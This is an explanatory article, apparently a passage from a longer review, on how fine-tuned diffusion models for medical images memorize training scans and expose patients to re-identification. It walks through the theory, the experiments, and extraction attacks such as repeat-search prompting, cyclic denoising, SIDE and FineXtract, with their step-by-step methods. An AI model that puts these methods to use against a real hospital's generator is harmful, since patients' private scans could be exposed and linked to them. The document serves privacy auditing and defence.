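# Memorization and patient re-identification risk in fine-tuned medical image generators

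## Medical image generators and what they can leak

A medical image generator is a machine-learning model that produces synthetic X-rays, MRI scans or other clinical images. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Hospitals and research groups use generators to enlarge small datasets and to share synthetic images instead of patient data. However, a generator can reproduce scans from its training data, and someone may be able to identify the patient from a reproduced scan.

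Suppose a hospital has 3,000 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. It removes names and dates, then uses the X-rays to further train Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion originally learned from billions of ordinary captioned pictures, but the further-trained model can produce a plausible X-ray from a prompt such as "small left-sided pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). The hospital now wants to publish this model so that others can develop diagnostic software without seeing its archive.

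This hospital is imaginary, but Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) used the same method in *RoentGen* to adapt Stable Diffusion with X-rays and report summaries from a Boston hospital. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, released a successor, RoentGen-v2, together with 565,154 synthetic X-rays. The version they selected took around 14 GPU-hours to train, so very few hospitals will find such training too expensive. Both groups used MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified collection that approved researchers can already download, so a leak from their models would expose less than a leak from a model trained on a private archive.

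### How a diffusion model works

Training starts from real images. For each one, the training program draws random noise, picks a step number *t*, and mixes image and noise in proportions that depend on *t*:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where practically nothing of the image remains. A neural network, usually of a type called a U-Net, receives the mixture, the step number and the conditioning *y* (for the hospital, the text of the report). Its task is to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average squared error:

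$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

Subtracting the noise from a noisy scan recovers the original, so a program that predicts the noise in its training scans well can also reconstruct those scans well, and this is what causes copying. The program also goes through the same scans repeatedly during training, 28 times for the selected version of RoentGen-v2.

To make a new image, the program feeds the network pure noise and a prompt, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and feeds the result back in. Chambon and colleagues used 75 such rounds. No patient's scan enters here, so any resemblance to a particular patient's scan must come from the weights, the prompt or chance. Different starting noise should give a different image for the same prompt, but *MemControl* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) shows a fine-tuned X-ray generator that kept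 returning nearly the same image, including the artefacts in the original scan.

Running all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed working on a compressed version of each image, called the latent. An encoder network shrinks each image before training, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into pixels in a single pass. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, each holding a few numbers. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. The compression is designed to drop only detail too fine for the eye to notice, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a patient's anatomy.

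### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DreamBooth

Fine-tuning continues the same training on new images, starting from weights that already encode much about images in general. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the U-Net may change. Some teams also train the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Dutt and colleagues left it fixed, whereas Chambon and colleagues trained it and got images closer to real X-rays. Either way, the hospital ends up with a complete new model as large as the original.

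LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with $W_0+BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, that means 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. They developed the method for language models, and on GPT-3 it cut the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

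A LoRA file is small and easy to share on its own, since anyone with the public base model can add it back in. Its small size doesn't make it safe, because training on the patient scans shaped everything the file adds to the base model. The base model may also contain patient data. For example, *CoRPA* (2025), a study of misleading synthetic X-rays, applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion weights that another project had already trained on X-rays and put online.

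*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) was designed to place one particular subject, such as a dog or backpack, in new scenes, given three to five photographs of it. The method pairs each photograph with a prompt that joins a rare word to the class name ("dog"), and fine-tunes the model until the rare word produces that subject. A second loss term trains the model on its own pictures of ordinary dogs, so that it can still generate other dogs.

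DreamBooth aims to keep the subject recognisable, which can be a privacy problem when the subject is a patient. Ruiz and colleagues warn that long training tends to make outputs revert to the original views. Chambon and colleagues, who used a DreamBooth-style X-ray model as a baseline, describe it as easy to overfit and low in diversity. DreamBooth specifies the training data and loss, while LoRA restricts which weights change, so a group can use both at once. A release note that mentions only one may therefore describe the method incompletely.

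### Why groups publish synthetic scans, and in what form

Annotated scans are scarce because trained experts must label them, and the shortage is worse for small patient groups. Of the 66,760 X-rays in RoentGen-v2's training set, 2,452 came from patients recorded as Asian; the synthetic set has 97,903 images for that group. Hospitals could ease the shortage by sharing real scans, but Moroianu and colleagues cite privacy regulations, institutional barriers and the limited success of such efforts so far.

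Synthetic scans can work as training material for some purposes. In a test by Chambon and colleagues, a diagnostic classifier trained on 30,000 synthetic X-rays scored 0.80 on real ones, against 0.82 for a classifier trained on 30,000 real X-rays (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025) discuss treating "a model as a dataset", where the hospital sends the generator and recipients make their own images. They present synthetic data as a way to share without compromising privacy, but concede that a model able to replicate its training images might reveal patient information.

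What an outsider can do depends on what the hospital releases. The most limited option is a fixed set of synthetic images. The outsider can study them, train on them and compare them with scans from elsewhere, but cannot request more. The hospital can inspect every image before release, which helps if the inspection looks for copies. RoentGen-v2's automatic filter rejected images that did not match the requested sex, race or age, but it did not check for copies, so an exact replica of a training scan could pass.

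A set of generated images with no copies of training scans also doesn't show that the model can't produce them. A model that produces no copies in 5,000 images might still produce some in the next 5,000. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) uses separate scores for a model's capacity to reproduce a given scan and for the reproductions that appear in a finite sample.

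A query interface, such as a web page or an API (a way for other software to send requests), lets the outsider choose the prompts. The outsider can repeat one prompt thousands of times or write one to fit a particular patient. The hospital keeps some control because it can log requests, limit their number, filter the outputs or shut the service down.

Open weights remove those controls. The outsider can generate without limit, examine the network's noise predictions on any scan they hold, fine-tune the model further and switch off its safeguards. Chambon and colleagues disabled Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker because it kept flagging medical prompts. Dutt and colleagues note that anyone with the model can also turn off defences that rewrite risky prompts. Open weights have legitimate uses that the other forms of release do not allow. *RoentMod*, for instance, turns RoentGen's weights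 into a tool that edits existing X-rays. But the hospital cannot recall weights, including LoRA files, once people have downloaded them.

### Four different harms

People use "leakage" for several events that need separate tests. The simplest is when a generator outputs a copy of a training image. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, imagine a user who gives a brain-MRI generator a generic request, with no patient in mind, and gets a handful of images. One is a near-replica of a training scan, with the same distinctive anatomy. The user has no training set to compare it with, so they see only a plausible brain and don't know that the generator has released a copy.

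In an extraction attack, an outsider without the training set deliberately recovers training images and can tell them from the model's other outputs. Dutt and colleagues tested for this by generating many images per prompt and treating groups of near-identical outputs as probable copies. They counted 356 extracted images after full fine-tuning on chest X-rays, and none from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning. The count comes from one attack on one dataset, so another hospital should not expect the same number. An extracted image shows an unidentified person's chest, which does not tell the attacker whether someone they know was among the hospital's patients.

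Membership inference starts with a candidate image and tests whether it was in the training set. Suppose an insurer has a customer's chest X-ray, and a hospital trained its generator only on patients of its lung cancer clinic. If the test indicates that the X-ray was in the training set, the insurer learns that the customer attended the clinic, even if the generator never produced a copy of the image. Tonekaboni and colleagues note more generally that inclusion in a cohort can reveal that a patient has a condition, or at least that doctors were looking for it. A hospital that finds no copies among its synthetic images therefore still knows little about whether membership can be inferred.

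The same test can also reveal membership without identifying the patient. A researcher who runs it on an anonymous scan from another archive learns that the hospital trained on that scan, but not whose it is.

Re-identification links a generated copy of a training scan to a named patient. Dutt and colleagues describe the usual method, in which someone with partial information uses a network that judges whether two scans show the same patient. A former clinic employee with a named X-ray from two years ago could match it to a copy from the generator and see a disease that the older image does not show. Unlike the other harms, re-identification requires both a copy good enough to match and some outside information to match it with.

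Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore rate an isolated scan without identifiers as a lower immediate risk, but this doesn't settle whether the scan is legally anonymous. The risk also varies with the body part. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) singles out brain MRI, where the folds of the cortex and the borders of lesions may be enough to identify someone.

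### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Much of the best-known evidence on copying comes from generators trained from scratch, meaning from random starting weights and on medical scans alone. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), Scardace and colleagues describe an early study by Dar and colleagues, whose models leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images (scans of blood vessels) and 33% of a larger set of knee MRIs. They also cite later work by Dar's group on several types of scan, in which the models memorized over 37% of patient records and nearly 70% of the generated images were copies.

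The hospital in the example instead fine-tuned a general model, which Dutt and colleagues call the typical workflow in medical imaging. Other work mostly supports this. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several X-ray generators adapted from Stable Diffusion, along with others that groups built on X-ray data, one of them with about 650,000 images. *JustLLMGRPO* (2026) also uses an adapted model, a chest X-ray version of the newer generator Sana.

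Percentages from one setting do not carry over to the other, and it is unclear whether they would overstate or understate the risk. A fine-tuned model starts with weights that already handle edges, textures and shapes, so it may depend less on individual scans. But it is also large, takes text prompts and is often fine-tuned on few patients, and Scardace and colleagues list high capacity, conditioning and small cohorts among the factors that increase memorization. Chambon and colleagues noticed overfitting when they trained on a few hundred images. They also trained a version of their generator with a randomly initialised U-Net, but they compared it with the fine-tuned version on image quality and did not count copies from either.

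## Why a generator copies some of its training images

A diffusion model learns to restore training scans from noisy versions, and the best possible model for that task would generate only copies of the training scans. Real networks fall short of this optimum by an amount that depends mainly on the number of scans, their captions, the length of training and the size of the network.

### The perfect denoiser for a finite training set

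The mathematics is simplest if the network predicts the clean image instead of the noise, and if training adds noise without also fading the image. Neither choice affects the conclusion, since subtracting the predicted image from the noisy input gives the predicted noise. Call the training images $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let $n$ be Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$. The average squared error of the network $D$ is then

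$$L(D;\sigma)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\lVert D(y_i+n;\sigma)-y_i\rVert^2$$

Any of the training images could have produced a given noisy input $x$, but the closer ones are likelier to have done so. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. The network can give only one answer for each $x$, so its best answer minimises the squared errors against all the training images, weighted by those likelihoods:

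$$\sum_{i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\lVert D(x;\sigma)-y_i\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x;\sigma)$ to zero gives the solution, which *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives in full:

$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

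The perfect denoiser therefore returns a weighted average of the training images.

Suppose there are only two training scans, A and B, and the noisy input lies at a squared distance of 10 from A and 30 from B. At $\sigma=1$ the weights are proportional to $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-15}$, so A's weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times larger and the output is almost exactly A. At $\sigma=2$ A still has 92% of the weight. At $\sigma=5$ the exponents are −0.2 and −0.6, so A has only about 60% and the output is a blurred mixture of the two scans. For a given $\sigma$, the relative weights depend only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 20 here. Real scans consist of thousands of numbers, so the differences are usually much larger, and one scan can have nearly all the weight while the input is still very noisy.

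Generation runs from high noise to low. If the denoiser minimizes the training loss exactly, the early steps blend many training images and later steps put more of the weight on fewer of them. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove that as the last noise level approaches zero, the output becomes the training image nearest to that step's input. This holds whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. In a latent diffusion model, the copy is a latent, which the decoder turns back into a scan. A generator can produce new images only to the extent that its denoiser departs from this optimum.

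### Why new images come first and copies later

Most generators do not simply reproduce their training images. When Gu and colleagues trained a standard diffusion model on 50,000 small photographs, they found no copies among 10,000 outputs. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) group the explanations into three kinds. The network may be too small to store the dataset, training may stop before the model reaches the optimum, where it would only reproduce training images, or the architecture may favour general patterns over particular pictures. They consider the question largely settled for large datasets, where copying would begin only after more training than anyone does in practice. A hospital with a few thousand scans cannot rely on this, because copying begins sooner on smaller datasets.

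Most of the evidence on timing comes from *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces and checked their outputs during training. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many faces there were. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it started much later with larger sets. On these figures, a network trained on fewer than roughly 330 images starts copying before it has learned to draw a good face. With 10,000 faces, copying would start almost three million steps after image quality levelled off.

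Copying comes later in training because the function the network has to fit has two parts. One part is smooth and would be nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The other consists of sharp local corrections that pull a slightly noisy input towards one training image. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) shows in a simplified model that the time needed to fit the local corrections grows at least in proportion to the number of images. Roughly speaking, each of the *N* images contributes only 1/*N* of the training error, so the network learns each image's correction more slowly as the dataset grows.

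Favero and colleagues also trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and started both from the same random noise. For a long stretch of training, the two models produced nearly identical pictures. Then their outputs diverged, and each model's pictures came to resemble its own training set. The early output therefore hardly depended on which people were in the data, which is what a hospital would want from a generator it plans to share. A separate experiment with networks of about half a billion parameters showed the same order of events, so a model with more than enough capacity to store its training set can still go through a phase without copies.

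Larger networks start copying sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. Gu and colleagues measured a network's capacity to memorize as the largest training set for which at least 90% of outputs are copies. This capacity was about 1,000 images for their basic network and about 5,000 for a network 2.5 times as wide. Adding depth raised the capacity at first and then lowered it, perhaps because very deep networks are harder to train.

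The learning rate, which scales each weight update, may also affect copying. The weights at which a generator copies its training images lie in a narrow minimum of the training error, and *Taking a Big Step* (2025) argues that training with a large learning rate cannot settle there. In Marion and Wu's runs, raising the learning rate did not make copying start proportionally earlier, which they link to a limit on how much larger updates can speed up training. They also point out that the argument about the narrow minimum concerns where training ends and does not explain what happens before then.

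When a generator starts copying depends on both how often it has processed each image and how many images it is trained on. In Marion and Wu's runs, which used batches of 16 to 128 images, copying started after about the same number of passes through the data, whatever the batch or dataset size. The number of passes is therefore a useful guide for ordinary training runs. But Bonnaire and colleagues ran a test in which every step used the whole dataset, so after a given number of steps, all the models had processed each of their images the same number of times. The models trained on more images still started copying later.

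### What this implies for fine-tuning on few patients

A hospital that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion trains a very large network on a small dataset, often for many passes. Suppose the hospital with 3,000 X-rays uses the same batch size and number of training steps as RoentGen-v2, which was trained on 66,760 scans for 28 passes. The hospital's model would then train on each X-ray about 620 times. A number of steps that was reasonable for the larger dataset could take a model trained on the smaller one well into the copying phase.

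Pretraining on billions of pictures doesn't prevent copying. Favero and colleagues found the same two phases when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of captioned web images. When Gu and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on 400 photographs that all had the same caption, 22% of the outputs were copies. They found no copies when they used LoRA at rank 16. With full fine-tuning on 2,000 photographs, fewer than 0.1% of the outputs were copies. These numbers come from everyday photographs and one training schedule, so they don't show that 2,000 is a safe number of scans.

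The theory also may not fully apply to fine-tuning. Bonnaire and colleagues started from random weights, used images of 32 by 32 pixels and tested networks of at most 16 million parameters. A pretrained model may already have learned much of the smooth part, in which case it would need fewer steps to produce good scans and the hospital could stop earlier. But groups usually fine-tune with small learning rates, which would remove any protection that large rates give. The 300 steps per image are also unlikely to carry over to X-rays, because copying depends on image size. Gu and colleagues' basic network could mostly copy a set of about 8,000 images at 8 by 8 pixels but only about 1,000 at 32 by 32.

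Image-quality scores are a poor guide to when to stop training. The most common one, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), compares summary statistics of generated and real images. Marion and Wu found almost the same FID against training images as against held-out ones, even as their model went from generating new images to copying. Gu and colleagues report near-best FID for models that were mostly copying. The denoising error on held-out scans is more informative because it starts to rise while the error on training scans is still falling. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, the gap between the two errors opened some time before the first copies appeared.

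### How a caption becomes a retrieval key

Conditioning changes the optimum. If the network also receives a label or caption $c$, the best answer for that caption averages only over the training images that carry it:

$$D^*(x;\sigma,c)=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} w_i\,y_i$$

The weights have the same form as before, but they now sum to 1 within the group, so each caption in effect has its own small training set. If only one scan has a given caption, its weight is 1. The perfect denoiser then returns that scan for every input at every noise level, including pure noise, so the caption alone is enough to retrieve it.

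Gu and colleagues tested this with labels that had no connection to the images. When they trained on 5,000 images, about 10% of the outputs were copies if all the images shared one label, and more than 90% were copies if each image was randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels. On the full set of 50,000 photographs, the model trained without labels never produced a copy, but when each photograph had its own label, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. Because the labels were unrelated to the images, they served only to distinguish one image from another.

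A text-to-image model is a less extreme case. It splits each caption into tokens (words or parts of words), and different captions share most of their tokens and are processed by the same network weights. An unusual token can still single out an image. Studies summarised in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that highly specific captions are a major cause of copying, and that the network's attention concentrates on a few tokens when a prompt triggers a copy. In hospital data, such a token might be a rare diagnosis, an implant's brand name or even the placeholder that replaces a deleted name. Someone who knows about a patient's unusual condition could then write a prompt that retrieves the scan, even if they haven't seen the report.

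### Rare marks inserted into training scans

Mischa Dombrowski and Bernhard Kainz, in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, tested what happens to rare features by inserting small marks into a few training images and looking for the marks in the generators' output. A mark stands in for something an outsider might know about a patient, such as a swallowed ring. Some marks were plain grey circles, and others were realistic patches from other images, such as part of a medical device blended into a place where none of the real X-rays had one.

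One classifier checked each generated image for the mark, and another checked whether the image showed the same person as the marked training scan. If both were positive, the generator had copied the scan. If the mark appeared on a different person, that would mean the generator had learned the feature and could apply it to new patients, which is the desired outcome. If the mark never appeared, the generator had not retained it.

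Without conditioning, the generators did not reproduce a unique mark on one training image when they were trained on large sets of chest X-rays or breast tissue slides. When they were trained on a small set of eye images, they reproduced the mark dozens of times, and in the experiment on training length, every output with the mark was an exact copy of the marked image.

Dombrowski and Kainz then trained generators on 38,493 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with four kinds of conditioning: a diagnostic class, the summary text of the report, an outline of the lungs, or a list of image features from another network. They put the marks in scans with either rare or common conditioning. They measured rarity by surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is the frequency of the condition, so a class that covers one scan in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. For text, they added up the surprisal of the tokens.

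Different marks appeared in 1, 5, 10 and 20 training scans. The table shows how many generated images contained each mark and, in brackets, how many of those also copied the marked scan. A generator that reproduced the marks in proportion to the training data would have produced about 50, 100 and 200 images with the marks that appeared in 5, 10 and 20 scans.

| Conditioning | Where the marks were | Mark in 5 scans | Mark in 10 scans | Mark in 20 scans |
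|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report text | Rare | 55 (47) | 111 (108) | 195 (180) |
| Report text | Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image features | Rare | 23 (23) | 34 (33) | 57 (57) |
| Image features | Common | 0 | 0 | 21 (15) |
| Diagnostic class | Rare | 0 | 1 (1) | 38 (22) |
| Diagnostic class | Common | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| Lung outline | Rare or common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With rare report texts, the generator reproduced the marks about as often as they occurred in the training data, nearly always by copying the whole scan. But when given a common standard phrase that accompanied 50 training scans, 20 of which had the same mark, it produced 500 images without the mark. Dombrowski and Kainz attribute this to the phrase's tokens being ordinary words that occur in many other reports, which keeps the network from tying the mark to the phrase.

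The researchers conclude that generators either forget a rare feature or memorize the entire image around it, with some exceptions. In the rarest diagnostic class, 16 of the 38 generated images with the mark did not match a marked training scan, although they were blurry. Generators without conditioning showed early signs of adding the mark to new images once it appeared in three training X-rays or four training tissue slides, but they did so very rarely. With nine marked X-rays in the training data, only one of 50,000 generated images had the mark. The zero counts for lung outlines are also less reassuring than they look, because the generator failed to produce usable images from the unusual outlines.

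In the conditional experiments, a mark found in only one training scan never appeared in a generated image. Dombrowski and Kainz take this as a sign that truly unique features are fairly safe, but their own results with the small set of eye images are evidence against applying this to small collections. The test also counts an image as memorized only if the mark is visible, so if a generator had copied a patient's scan and smoothed the mark away, the result would have counted as forgetting.

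### Measuring how strongly a model is drawn to one scan

Finding a rare copy by generating thousands of images is slow, so Dombrowski and Kainz also propose an indicator called *t′*. The auditor takes a marked training scan, adds noise up to a level *t* on a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), lets the model denoise the result, and repeats this 16 times. The indicator *t′* is the highest noise level from which at least one run still ends in the same scan, according to both classifiers. For a caption that belongs to one scan, the perfect denoiser would score 1 because it returns that scan even from pure noise.

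In a trial on very small images, a model trained on 1,080 retina pictures scored 0.998, and one trained on 78,468 chest X-rays scored 0.206. A score well above zero isn't alarming in itself, because any good denoiser can restore a lightly noised scan it has never seen. It would help an auditor to compare the score with the same figure for held-out scans.

The indicator can be high even when a sample contains no copies. A model trained on 7,001 full-size chest X-rays scored 0.72 but reproduced no marked scan among 30,000 images. An identity classifier that confuses similar patients will also raise the score. A low score does not rule out copying. The calculation requires 16 runs at every noise level for every scan, and classifiers trained for the dataset. Dombrowski and Kainz therefore recommend it for scans that experts have identified as high-risk.

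### What forgetting costs patients with rare disease

A generator that omits rare features can pass a test for copies and still serve some patients badly. With 7,001 training X-rays, proportional sampling would have produced about four marked images, but the generator produced none. If the missing feature were an unusual tumour, diagnostic software trained on the synthetic scans would have no examples of it. Shrinking the network doesn't solve the problem. Dombrowski and Kainz found that smaller models produced fewer copies, but did so by leaving out rare features.

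Patients with rare diseases are also more exposed to copying. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that severe class imbalance makes a model more likely to memorize the smaller classes, and rare diseases tend to have rare captions. Dombrowski and Kainz recommend class labels or outlines over unusual phrases, but replacing detailed reports with broad labels protects patients only if the labels are common. In their study, the rarest class had 114 training scans and still produced 22 copies. Merging it into a larger class would reduce the risk, but users could no longer request the disease by name.

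More scans of the disease from different patients would ease both problems, but hospitals often want synthetic scans because they have too few real ones. It is still unclear how much the forgetting matters in practice, because Dombrowski and Kainz did not measure whether diagnostic software does worse without the rare features. They also note that some marks may have been present but too faint for the classifier to detect. Their marks were unrelated to the captions, whereas a radiologist would normally describe a real rare disease in the report. That description gives the generator a better chance of learning what the disease looks like, but it also gives an outsider the words to request it in a prompt.

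## Extracting training images from a released generator

An outsider who wants scans from a hospital's archive has to make the generator produce copies and then recognise them without seeing the originals. Some attacks work through a query interface, while others need the weights, and one also uses the public model that the hospital fine-tuned.

### Sending prompts and looking for repeats

The best-known attack requires only the ability to send prompts. If a generator returns nearly the same image for a prompt regardless of the starting noise, it is probably reproducing a training image. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used this similarity to recover training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million captioned images.

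They assumed the attacker knows some training captions, and they focused on images that appear many times in the training data, since models copy those far more often. To find them, they computed an embedding of every training image (a list of numbers that is similar for similar images) and selected the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in all. For each pair of images generated from the same caption, a program divided both into 16 tiles and recorded the distance between the corresponding tiles that differed most. Comparing whole images had produced false matches, such as between pictures with the same grey background. If at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical to one another, the program flagged them as a probable copy.

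To score the attack, Carlini and colleagues compared the results with the training set. They counted an image as extracted if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15, where

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

and $d$ is the number of pixel values. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They found 94 such images, and a manual check of the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs added 13 near-copies. (The paper gives the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107.) The top of the ranking contained 50 copies without a single false alarm, so an attacker without the training set could have trusted it.

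Most of the about 100 pictures copied using 350,000 captions occurred at least 100 times in the training data, whereas a hospital worries mainly about scans that occur once. Carlini and colleagues looked for copies of pictures that occur once by targeting those least like the rest of the training set. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion but 3 of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model, and all three were unique in its training data. They suggest that Imagen copies more because it is larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset. A hospital's fine-tuning set is far smaller than either model's training set. Dutt and colleagues used the same search for repeats to attack a fine-tuned X-ray generator.

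Developers can run the same procedure as an audit. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to two versions of an older model. One was trained after removing only exact duplicates from the data, and the other after removing near-duplicates as well. The second version produced a fifth as many suspected copies as the first.

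The number of images an attacker must generate depends on the target. To attack all 3,000 of a hospital's X-rays in this way, an outsider would need every caption and 1.5 million generated images, which a limit on requests could prevent. Someone targeting a single patient whose condition they can describe might need only 500.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Some interfaces may also let a user upload an image, add a chosen amount of noise and have the model denoise the result. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) shows that this access is enough to recover training images without captions. The attack adds noise and denoises thousands of times, using each output as the next input, and looks for long stretches in which the image barely changes. The model tends to denoise a noisy version of a memorized image back to that image,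 so a sequence that reaches one can stay there.

One run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 started from an unrelated photograph and added noise up to a level of 0.86, where 1 is pure noise. The pictures kept changing, then settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a room with a white couch. Both are stock scenes into which online shops paste different artworks, and earlier researchers had traced both to duplicated training images.

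With too little noise, the sequence ends in blank images or simple patterns, so an image that persists is not necessarily a copy of a training image. The run took 10,000 cycles and produced two scenes that are common on the web, so it is weak evidence about scans that occur only once in the training data.

### Measuring how much the prompt changes the prediction

Anyone with the weights can check a prompt for copying without finishing an image. Text-to-image models usually make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use the average size of that difference as a signal of memorization:

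$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert_2$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $T$ is the number of steps. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise largely determines the layout, and the prompt changes the prediction only moderately. A memorized caption produces the same picture from any starting noise, so it must change the prediction much more, which makes $d$ large.

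Wen and colleagues tested the signal on 500 prompts known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion and 2,000 they assumed did not. Using one step of one image, they detected 76% of the memorized prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others in 0.2 seconds. With four images and ten steps, the detection rate rose to 98%. Looking for repeats among 16 finished images took about 40 seconds per prompt and detected 52%.

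At these speeds, one graphics processor could screen all 3,000 of the hospital's captions in about ten minutes, while generating 500 images for each would take around six weeks. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce up to 30 false alarms, which someone would have to check by generating images. Screening requires the captions, so it suits the hospital better than an outsider who has to guess them. Partial copies give a somewhat weaker signal. A threshold set on varied web captions also may not suit X-ray reports, which share much of their wording.

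### Inventing labels for a generator that has none

A generator without prompts or labels might seem safer, because an outsider has no caption to enter. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, get around this by deriving labels from the generator's own images. The attacker needs the weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a large set of images and compute an embedding of each.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters, and discard any cluster whose members are not much alike.
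3. Label each image with the nearest remaining cluster.
4. For a small generator, train a classifier to recognise the cluster from a noisy image. For a large one such as Stable Diffusion, use LoRA to fine-tune it on the labelled images, so that the cluster label works like a prompt.
5. Generate new images, steering each towards a randomly chosen cluster.

With a small generator, the attacker steers by adding a multiple of the classifier's gradient at every step. The gradient shows what change to the noisy image would make the chosen cluster more likely. A tight cluster contains many similar outputs, some of which may be copies of one training image, and its label narrows the generator's options as a rare caption does.

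Chen and colleagues tested SIDE on small photographs, celebrity faces and web images, and report that it often recovered training images from unlabelled models more effectively than other attacks did from labelled ones. They measured both how often outputs matched training images and how many different training images were matched, because a generator can return one picture hundreds of times. They found these matches by comparing outputs with the training set. SIDE makes copies more frequent but doesn't identify them, so a real attacker would still have to find them, for instance by looking for repeats.

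### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base

If the base model is public, an attacker can also compare it with the fine-tuned model. Any difference between the two comes from the private images and the way the hospital trained on them. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents FineXtract, an attack that uses this difference to steer sampling towards the fine-tuning set. The attacker usually knows which base model to download, since a LoRA file is useless without it.

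Wu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a blend of the base model and the private data. If $p_\theta$ is the distribution of images from the base model, $p_{\theta'}$ that of the fine-tuned model and $q$ that of the fine-tuning images, they assume

$$p_{\theta'}(x)\propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with training. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a weighted sum. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, so the predictions combine with the same weights:

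$$\epsilon_{\theta'}=(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_\theta+\lambda\,\epsilon_q$$

The attacker can compute $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$, and solving for the unknown $\epsilon_q$ gives

$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta),\qquad w=1/\lambda$$

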